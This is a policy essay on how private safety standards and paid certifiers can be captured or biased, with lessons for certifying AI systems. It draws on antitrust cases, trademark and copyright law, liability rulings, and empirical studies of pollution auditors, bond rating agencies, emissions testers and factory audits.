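Radiant Burners, a company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, a nonprofit whose members included gas utilities and burner makers, ran testing laboratories and put a seal of approval on burners that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice but never got the seal. According to the court's opinion on FindLaw, Radiant's complaint alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that competitors influenced the tests, and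 that utilities refused to supply gas to burners without the seal.

The lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant had not alleged any harm to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court revived it in January 1961 in *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company*, reasoning that Radiant could not sell its burners, however good they were, if buyers could not get gas for them. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true and awarded no damages. Radiant was still suing the association the following year, in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association* (1962).

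The American Gas Association (1960) told the court that it had only applied its standard, which required metal where Radiant used ceramic. It added that owners of certification marks are expected under trademark law to control who uses them. This was a fairly good defence, since a seal means little if products that fail the standard can carry it. But a standard that names a material can exclude a new design even if nobody rigs a test. UL 859 avoids this problem for hair dryers because manufacturers can choose how to meet its requirements.

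#### A letter about boilers

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, required a device that automatically cuts off the fuel. The code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel so that a momentary dip in the surging, bubbling water would not shut the boiler down.

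In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) recounts what followed. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff routinely sent such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered the letter he had helped write. He treated the reply as unofficial so that he did not have to show it to the full subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on the society's stationery.

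The reply warned that a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. This did not follow from the code, because a device mounted high enough could delay and still stop the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. ASME sent Hydrolevel a partial correction in June 1972, but customers remained wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and commended James for being forthright. His part in drafting the reply came out only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel then sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

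In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because he was so good at getting code committees to favour the company's products. The executive called this a "planned strategy" and credited it for the company's market share of more than 70%.

The trial court entered a judgment of over $7 million against ASME. An appeals court found the damages excessive, and ASME settled for $4.75 million. McDonnell & Miller had already settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000, so McDonnell & Miller, which stood to gain from the letter, paid only about 13% of the total.

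The Supreme Court held ASME liable because Hardin had appeared to speak for it, even if it neither knew of the scheme nor gained from it. The majority reasoned that if ignorance were a defence, the owner of a standard would do best to supervise its people as little as possible. ASME's nonprofit status did not protect it, because its codes brought it fees, prestige and influence. Three dissenting justices objected that one fraudulent answer could ruin an organisation that received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. That risk is real, but the majority seems to have been right about incentives. After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began to publish its interpretations, and in a few cases its reviewers found technical errors that it then corrected.

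Hardin's employer was Hartford Steam Boiler, which inspected and insured boilers, so one might have expected him to care about getting the safety question right. But an insurer pays when it approves a dangerous product and pays nothing when it turns away a safe one. AIUC's insurance policies likewise give it a reason not to be lax, but they do not give it a reason to be fair to a developer with an unfamiliar design. (Hartford may also have had a more direct interest, since the conglomerate that controlled it bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.)

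#### A packed vote

Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, used a vote to keep a competitor's plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it as law. The code allowed steel conduit, and Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, proposed allowing plastic too. One of the association's expert panels agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

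According to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with others in the industry to pack the meeting with new members whose only function was to vote against the proposal. Allied Tube recruited 155 of the 230 new members. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The steel makers had followed the letter of the association's rules and argued that this made their conduct lawful. They also argued that they deserved the same immunity as people who lobby a legislature, because so many governments copied the code. The Court rejected both arguments because a private association whose members have a financial stake in the result is not a legislature, and it cannot make its members' conduct lawful by adopting rules that fail to guard against bias. The jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8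 million, according to Judge Lumbard of the appeals court, and antitrust law triples such awards, bringing the total to $11.4 million.

Plastic conduit raised a real safety question because it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. Safety standards are useful for excluding competitors partly because a company can nearly always find some hazard in a rival's product, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is sincere.

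#### How the cases apply to a company

All three standards belonged to associations without shareholders, yet companies with products to sell were able to use them against competitors. An association is open to this kind of capture because it needs experts, who mostly work for the companies the standard affects. A company that owned an AI safety standard outright would have no annual meeting that others could pack with voters, but an AI developer could still influence it as an investor or as its largest customer.

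A single owner might also be harder to sue. The main antitrust rule in these cases forbids agreements that restrain trade, and each case involved several parties acting together. If a company writes its own standard and decides alone to turn a competitor away, there is no agreement to challenge. The competitor would have to prove unlawful monopolisation, which the FTC failed to do in its case against Rambus. American antitrust law is therefore stricter with a committee than with a single owner, although the single owner has more control over the text. The older cases would apply much more directly if two AI labs persuaded the owner to keep a third out.

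An honest owner has less to fear from these rulings. In the boiler case, the Supreme Court noted that the dispute did not involve a good-faith interpretation with a reasonable safety basis. An AI certifier that refuses to certify a system and records its safety reasons should be in a fairly strong legal position. This matters because a certifier that expected a lawsuit after every refusal would be tempted to approve every system.

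None of these courts had to decide whether keeping the product out made anyone less safe. If Radiant's burner really was safer than the approved ones, the association's seal made people less safe; otherwise, it mainly hurt Radiant and its customers. The rulings are good evidence that people misuse standards to protect sales, but weak evidence about whether that misuse leads to accidents.

### The rules for certification marks

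Trademark law has rules that apply to an owner acting alone. The statute, in GovInfo's copy, gives four grounds for cancelling the registration of a certification mark:

- The owner does not control how others use the mark.
- The owner makes or markets the goods or services that carry it.
- The owner lets people use it for something other than certification.
- The owner discriminates by refusing to certify somebody who meets the standard.

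Anyone who believes the registration damages them can ask for its cancellation, and the U.S. Code (2010) lets the FTC do so without paying the usual fee.

The rule against discriminatory refusals is the most valuable one for AI developers. Fromer (2017) explains in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* that it works much like compulsory licensing, because an owner has to certify even businesses it dislikes if they meet the standard. A patent owner takes on a similar duty only by making a FRAND promise. However, the American rule does not limit the certification fee. In the United Kingdom, according to Fromer, the government reviews certifiers' fees to keep them from shutting out businesses that would otherwise qualify.

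The rule has a large gap because the owner decides what the standard requires. Radiant could not have relied on the rule, since the standard required metal and its burner was ceramic. An AI company that owned the standard could likewise exclude a competitor by adding a requirement that the competitor's system did not meet, then applying the standard consistently.

#### Vague standards and weak remedies

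Fromer argues that owners rarely need to go even that far. An applicant for a certification mark must give the trademark office a copy of its standard, but the office does not require any particular level of detail. The registered standard for the R film rating, for example, is whether a film is an adult film "in the opinion of" the film industry's own association. Proving that an owner broke such a standard is very hard.

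Three of Fromer's examples show what this can lead to. A kosher certifier withheld its mark from a New York restaurant called Jezebel until the restaurant changed its name, although diners might have thought the mark concerned only the food. The producer of an independent film about a serial killer complained that studios had received an R rating for much gorier films. Small Swiss watchmakers objected when the owner of the "Swiss Made" mark raised the share of a watch's value that had to come from Switzerland, a change they said favoured larger companies. Fromer acknowledges that the examples are inconclusive and does not show that any of these owners acted in bad faith. In a way this supports the argument, because if a legal scholar cannot tell whether an owner cheated, a rejected applicant will struggle to prove it in court.

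Fromer also finds that nonprofit certifiers have similar incentives to for-profit ones. They can't pay out profits, but they can use fees to expand, hire better staff or support their other work, so they too have reason to favour large clients. This fits TRUSTe's gentle treatment of AOL when TRUSTe was still a nonprofit.

Even a public owner can turn away a qualified applicant. Rubin (2019), in *Missing the (Certification) Mark*, describes how Alaska's agriculture division refused its "Alaska Grown" mark to cannabis because it feared losing federal money, even though growers have to raise and sell every plant within the state. Rubin sees a "rights-remedies gap" in this area of law, meaning many violations of the rules have no adequate remedy.

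Cancellation is also a mild penalty. Registration gives the owner of a mark stronger remedies in federal court, but Fromer notes that an unregistered mark can still receive legal protection. An owner that lost its registration could keep issuing certificates, and buyers who asked for the mark by name might not notice. Bad publicity from the case would probably hurt the owner of a dominant AI mark more than the cancellation would.

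A government could write clear standards itself, but Fromer is wary of this because of what happened with organic food. After Congress ordered a national standard in 1990, officials and the industry argued over it for more than a decade, and critics soon complained that the result was out of date. A delay like that would make an AI standard useless. Fromer would instead let private owners write the standards but make them publish the text, explain their decisions, take comments on proposed changes and submit to random audits. Most of this would suit AI standards well, but taking comments first would slow an owner's response to a new kind of attack. The owner could avoid most of that delay by putting urgent changes into force at once and taking comments afterwards.

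#### Using an ordinary trademark instead

A company can avoid these rules by registering the name of its testing service as an ordinary trademark instead of a certification mark, then licensing customers to say that the service tested their products. Formally, the name identifies who did the testing. The owner of an ordinary trademark can generally refuse anyone a license, and it can also sell products under that name.

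This route has a legal weakness. Fromer points out that a mark certifying other companies' goods could not properly be registered as a trademark, because it does not identify a single seller. A competitor could argue that a name registered for a service is really a certification mark, and the result would depend on how customers used the name. To avoid this risk, a company could drop the logo and issue written reports, much as NVIDIA's laboratory can inspect partners' robots without giving them a mark.

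The FTC can act if a seal misleads buyers about who is behind it. *FTC Seal of Disapproval for “Selfie” Certification Marks* (Sandra Edelman, 2017) describes an FTC attorney's criticism of companies that certify themselves. In a 2017 case, the FTC objected that the paint maker Benjamin Moore had put a "Green Promise" seal on its paint without making clear that the seal was its own. A company can answer that objection by disclosing that it owns the seal. An AI lab with a strong reputation might be happy to do so, and its competitors would still have to accept its judgment of their products.

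The certification-mark rules also do not address the conflict of interest that worries AIUC's critics, which arises when a mark's owner sells insurance or advice to the companies it certifies.

### Who owns a standard once the law cites it

When a law cites a standard, people have to obey a text that a private body owns and may charge them to read. Public.Resource.Org, a small American nonprofit, posts such standards online for free. In 2013 three standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement: ASTM (which writes standards for materials and products), the National Fire Protection Association, and a society of heating and cooling engineers.

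In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for Public.Resource.Org. It held that posting a standard non-commercially, after the government has incorporated it into law, is fair use, an exception to copyright. The decision was fairly narrow, because the standards bodies kept their copyrights and the court did not say that a business could sell copies.

The standards bodies had argued that sales fund their work. Volunteer committees still need staff, meetings and editors. Without sales, the money might have to come from the companies that take part, and the richest of them could gain influence over the text. This is a serious argument, especially after the steel makers' packed vote, but Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about 15 years, and the standards bodies could not show that this had hurt their sales. ASTM's sales had grown. One likely reason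 is that engineers want the latest edition, whereas laws often cite an older one.

If sales of the standard fell, its owner would probably depend more on certification fees, which could be worse for safety than charging for the text. An owner earns the same from selling a copy whether or not the reader's product later passes, but one that relies on certification fees has a reason to please the companies it certifies. A company that already makes most of its money from certificates, as UL Solutions does, would lose little from free access and might gain, because more developers would read the standard and apply for certification.

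Other American courts have favoured access. In 2002 the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states held that when towns adopt a model building code, anybody may copy it as the law of those towns. In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order UpCodes, a website that sells subscriptions, to take down ASTM standards that building codes cite. ASTM appealed. This dispute matters more to commercial owners than the Washington case does, because a competing AI certifier, like UpCodes, would want to make money from the text.

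Congress could reverse some of these results. Under the Pro Codes bill, a standards body would keep its copyright in a standard that a law cites if it let the public read the text online for free. The bill won a majority in the House in July 2024 but failed because it was considered under a fast-track procedure that required two-thirds. Its supporters reintroduced it in 2025, and it will expire unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill is a reasonable compromise for people who only want to know what the law requires, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to copy the text, compare editions or publish the requirements alongside a criticism.

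#### The European ruling

The European Union relies on private standards even more openly. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request, and if a manufacturer follows one, its product is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of EU law. The EU's AI Act uses the same system for high-risk AI.

Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission in 2018 for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower court agreed with it. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed the Commission's reasons for refusing. The court did not abolish copyright in the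 standards. It ruled under a law on access to documents that EU institutions hold, so the ruling does not require owners to publish material they never gave the Commission.

That limit could matter for AI standards with secret tests. Suppose a law required developers to pass a company's security test, and the company published its general requirements but kept its attack prompts secret. Developers would then be unable to read everything the law required of them. The European court's reasoning suggests that this is a problem, but its order would not cover the prompts unless the Commission had a copy. Lawmakers could avoid the conflict by writing the required level of safety into the law and keeping only the test questions secret. They would also need someone independent to check that the questions matched the requirement.

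### Liability for a bad certificate

Competitors brought the antitrust cases because they had lost sales. When a certifier is too lenient, the victims are usually injured people rather than competitors, and they have found it harder to win in court.

In 1966 Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes and slipped on her kitchen floor. She said the soles were dangerously slippery on vinyl and that she had relied on the Good Housekeeping seal, which the magazine's publisher, Hearst, let the maker use in advertising. Hearst had told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. A trial court dismissed her claim, but in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969) a California appeals court let it go ahead. The judges held that a company that endorses a product for its own profit can be liable for negligence if a buyer relies on the endorsement and the product injures her.

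The court refused, however, to make Hearst liable without fault, because a seal implies at most that somebody examined samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory. Hearst would not have been liable for one badly made pair of an otherwise good shoe. The same limit seems sensible for AI certificates, although it is much harder to say what counts as an isolated defect when a developer updates its system every week.

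Proving reliance is a bigger obstacle. Hanberry had seen the seal, but a patient whose records leak from a hospital's AI system has probably never heard of the system's certificate. A certifier can also tell people not to rely on it, as TRUSTe did. Some American courts have been more generous to victims. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let a person injured by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a negligence claim against UL, which had approved the design.

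Courts have occasionally gone further and held an owner responsible for the standard itself. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, a nonprofit that set standards for its industry. William Snyder had caught HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984, when the association was still declining to recommend an indirect test that could have screened out some infected donors. The decision is unusual, but it bears on how strict a standard is and how quickly its owner revises it. The owner of an AI standard could face the same argument if it knew of a new danger and took too long to add a test for it.

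Legal liability raises a certifier's expected cost of a false pass, as insurance claims do for an insurer, but usually by much less. In the earlier example of rare harms, the chance of an insurance claim raised the certifier's threshold for honesty by $1 million. If victims had a one in ten chance of winning the same amount in court, the threshold would rise by $100,000.

#### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

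The largest recent test of certifiers' liability involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants around the world. EU law required an outside body to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

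Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. PIP had gone bankrupt, so the certifier was the obvious party with money. (AI certifiers could find themselves in the same position if their clients are startups, or if a statute shields certified developers from lawsuits, as some AI bills would.)

In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's records. It had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to determine whether a certifier that failed in these duties had to compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court held TÜV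 Rheinland liable for negligence in a case brought by other women.

A certifier that has to investigate only after a warning sign appears has little reason to look for one. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and could hide the industrial silicone before each visit. EU legislators addressed this problem more directly than the courts had, through 2017 medical device rules that require certifiers to inspect manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. The closest equivalent for an AI system would be to test the version customers use, through an ordinary customer's account, without telling the developer.

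## Experiments and statistical studies of paid certifiers

Court cases and scandals show how badly certifiers can behave, but not how often they behave badly. To measure that, researchers need many ordinary certificates and an independent way to tell which were wrong. They have done this for factory pollution and, less directly, for company bonds, car exhausts and factory working conditions, but none of these studies involves AI.

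### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules included some safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (nearly $500), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

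Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the rest, four things changed:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
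- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the unreformed group, whose auditors did not know this could happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. An auditor who invents a reading will probably put it just under the legal limit, since a very clean result might attract attention. For dust from boiler chimneys, the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit was as follows:

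| Plants | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Under the new arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Where plants chose their own auditors, the auditors put only 7% of the dust readings above the limit. The rechecks put 59% above it.

Across all the pollutants, auditors in the unreformed group reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, while the rechecks found 56%. The new arrangement cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, or by roughly 80%. If auditors never failed a reading that deserved to pass, about 66% of passes were genuine in the unreformed group, against 92% under the new arrangement. In the earlier example of a moderate AI standard, that rise in fidelity would increase the harm prevented from 139 units a year to 193.

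In the second year, 15 audit firms worked for plants in both groups. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where they worked under the new terms than at the others, so the new arrangement did not simply attract more honest auditors.

#### Did the plants clean up?

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants' (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, one common measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that average to about 148. The legal limit was 30, so a plant could pollute much less and still break the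 law. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for going slightly over a limit, but it ordered or threatened such steps in more than 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to bring a serious penalty. An honest AI certifier would likewise achieve little if developers could still sell systems that failed certification.

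The estimate for emissions is less secure than the one for false reports. It depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the unreformed group, and capping the top 1% of readings almost halves the effect. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the same plants had poor records before. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

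#### Which part did the work?

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few per group for reliable results. The changes also seem to depend on one another. Rechecks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would continue to attract work. Without rechecks, a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe, or accept the higher fee without doing better work.

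Two comparisons suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy had an effect of their own, so the Gujarat results do not prove that client payment alone caused the false reports. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new arrangement jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend, and nothing similar happened in the unreformed group. Auditors in the unreformed group also seem to have become more accurate after one of their plants had an unexpected recheck. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are much weaker evidence than the main result.

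Rechecking 20% of readings is also a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor faked one reading at each of ten plants, and the colleges chose their rechecks independently, they would have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one fake. The AI certifier in the earlier calculations had a 10% chance of being exposed, or 2% when harms were rare.

A court had set up the audit scheme and a public regulator ran it, so public control of the rules had not prevented dishonest auditing. A private owner of an AI standard could copy most of the reform. It could collect one fee from every developer, assign the auditors itself and pay a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests. But it would need a strong market position to do so. Unlike the plants in Gujarat, which could not change regulators, a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could otherwise move to another certification mark.

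### Who pays for a bond rating

Evidence from bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating agency grades how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the company borrow at a lower interest rate. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies it rated, while its main competitor, Standard & Poor's (S&P), kept charging investors until July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot easily explain this, since Moody's was rating the same bonds. Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth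 of a rating category on average, which cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose lower credit quality gave their issuers more to gain from a better grade. This fits Bolton and colleagues' prediction that agencies will be more lenient with valuable clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent study in which Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the issuer-paid agency probably had the most business at stake.

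Higher ratings can still be accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that an agency should get more private information from an issuer it has a contract with. After the switch to issuer-pay, the agencies that charged issuers predicted defaults relatively more accurately and promptly, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. On this view, S&P's ratings rose because it had learned more about the companies.

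The two findings are partly compatible. Ratings could become better at ranking companies while drifting upwards, and sophisticated investors could allow for the drift. A buyer cannot allow for it as easily with a pass/fail mark. Suppose that a certifier scores AI systems out of 100 and passes those with at least 70. Its clients give it better access, which makes its scores more precise, but its wish to please them adds five points to every score. The ranking improves, yet every system that deserved between 65 and 70 now passes. Better information from clients still matters for AI, because an outside auditor depends on the developer for access to the system, and developers may well be more open with an auditor they have chosen.

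Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored the ratings made more accurate judgements than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same owner, so an AI company that tests, certifies and insures could gain some accuracy by separating its testers from its sales staff, even without a change of ownership.

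A certifier can still be biased when somebody other than the company being certified pays. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards what the paying investors want, although scrutiny by a company's more sophisticated investors limits this. An investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high. Similarly, a hospital that has spent a year installing an AI system may not want to hear that it is unsafe. Gujarat's central fund avoided this problem because the auditor's pay did not depend on whether anybody liked the result.

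Issuers still pay the large rating agencies. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, and many observers doubt that penalties or damage to reputation are enough to deter an agency paid by its clients.

### When a new competitor arrives

Moody's and S&P long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds, and politicians often called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers from 1997. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport.

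Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies reacted. As Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose and became a poorer guide to both the interest rates that investors demanded and which companies would default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies with a low ("speculative") grade from S&P were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a good grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

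Companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch expanded most, and Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's borrowing or profits. This is evidence against the possibility that Fitch expanded mainly where defaults were hard to predict anyway. They suggest that the older agencies may have had less future profit to protect, as in Strausz's model, or that issuers may have shopped for ratings, as in the model of Bolton and colleagues. The first explanation seems more likely here, because Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch did, so issuers were not dropping them.

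Fitch's growth also changed how others used ratings. Until July 2005, a leading bond index classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. After that, it used the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. In the earlier example, where each AI certifier wrongly passed 10% of unsafe systems, only 1% passed both of two certifiers. If a buyer accepted any two passes out of three, 2.8% would get through. Adding an equally good certifier can therefore weaken the overall check if buyers also relax their rules.

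Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the evidence on Fitch with controls for unobserved differences between industries. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings, and concluded that competition does not inflate ratings. This does not refute everything Becker and Milbourn found, because ratings could have become less informative without becoming higher. But it makes Fitch's growth a weak basis for any general claim about competition.

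*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of government debt, suggests that DBRS, a smaller agency, gave relatively lenient ratings to gain market share. It also suggests that pressure from regulators makes agencies less tempted to inflate ratings for this purpose.

Patterson (2014) argues in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* that if competition did lower the quality of ratings, it was working normally. Competition makes firms serve their customers better, and a rating agency's paying customers want high ratings more than accurate ones.

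#### Car exhausts in New York

New York State licenses garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations cannot attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Servicing and repairs on a typical older car could bring a garage more than $2,000 a year, so losing a driver could cost it far more than the test fee.

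Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles and adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the area. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, each additional competitor let through roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

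Areas with many stations may differ from areas with few in other ways, so the researchers also looked at cases where competition should matter less. Some organisations, such as universities and police departments, ran stations that tested only their own vehicles and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Neither did pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

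The most useful comparison for AI is between cars whose tests were easier for stations to rig and cars whose tests were harder to rig. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer memory, but this also resets several indicators, which take many miles of driving to recover. New York let cars from 2000 or earlier take the test with two of these indicators unset, but allowed newer cars only one. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and made practically no difference for the newer ones. Stations faced the same competitors for both groups, so a modest change in the test removed most of the harm that competition seemed to cause.

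Bennett and colleagues estimate that, with no competitors nearby, a new station passed almost one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. They describe new stations as leading a race to the bottom because their pass rates rose more steeply with the number of competitors. But a new station would have become more lenient than an established one only with at least five competitors within 0.2 miles, and the average was 1.6. A startup that certifies AI in a market with few competitors therefore need not be the laxest certifier in it.

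The researchers acknowledge an important weakness in the study. Competitors were not assigned to stations at random, so they cannot be certain that competition caused the extra passes. They estimate that there were about 39,000 extra passes over the four years, and that these caused as much pollution as another million cars on the road. The pollution estimate seems too high because it assumes that every wrongly passed car was among the dirtiest 1%. But wrongly passed cars probably do pollute much more than average, and similarly, a few false certificates for very capable AI systems could matter more than many for harmless ones.

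### Training, repeat visits and who pays

Many large clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unsafe buildings and other breaches of a code of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them, so differences between auditing companies cannot explain the results.

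Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors reported, which may differ from the number that existed. A returning auditor might find fewer problems because the factory had fixed them after the last visit. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might also differ in other ways from those whose buyers pay. The rechecks in Gujarat could settle that kind of doubt, but this study had nothing similar. Its result on payment is still useful because it agrees with the results for bonds and pollution.

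Familiarity may make auditors less thorough, because people tend to look where they have found problems before, and an auditor who keeps meeting the same managers may start to see things their way. But Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's affairs, as it surely does with frontier AI systems. Replacing only part of the team may not be enough, since Short and colleagues found fewer reported violations if even one member had visited the site before.

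Training probably involves less of a trade-off. Experienced auditors learn skills such as how to tell that a factory uses child labour when no children are present on the day of the audit. In the follow-up study *Code Contingencies* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), suppliers improved more when the auditors were highly trained, especially if the monitoring programme also took a cooperative approach. For AI, this is an argument for accrediting individual testers on their skill as well as certifiers on their procedures.

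A nonprofit standard can fail in the same way as a commercial one if the audits are poor. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions created by a respected nonprofit. Short and colleagues point out that the exits and windows clearly violated the standard.

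Research has found that private inspectors are laxer when they have lucrative opportunities to sell other services. This matters for an owner such as NVIDIA, which inspects its partners' products and also sells components to those partners.

### Payment compared with competition

Client payment looks like a bigger threat to fidelity than competition between certifiers. In New York, the 39,000 extra passes equal about 2% of the failures that stations recorded, so giving every station a local monopoly would have caught few additional cars. By contrast, earlier studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The comparison is rough because the studies measure different things, the older tests were easier to rig, and a driver can travel further than 0.2 miles to find a lenient station.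 Even so, most of the cheating would probably have continued without nearby competitors, because stations would still have wanted to keep the driver's business.

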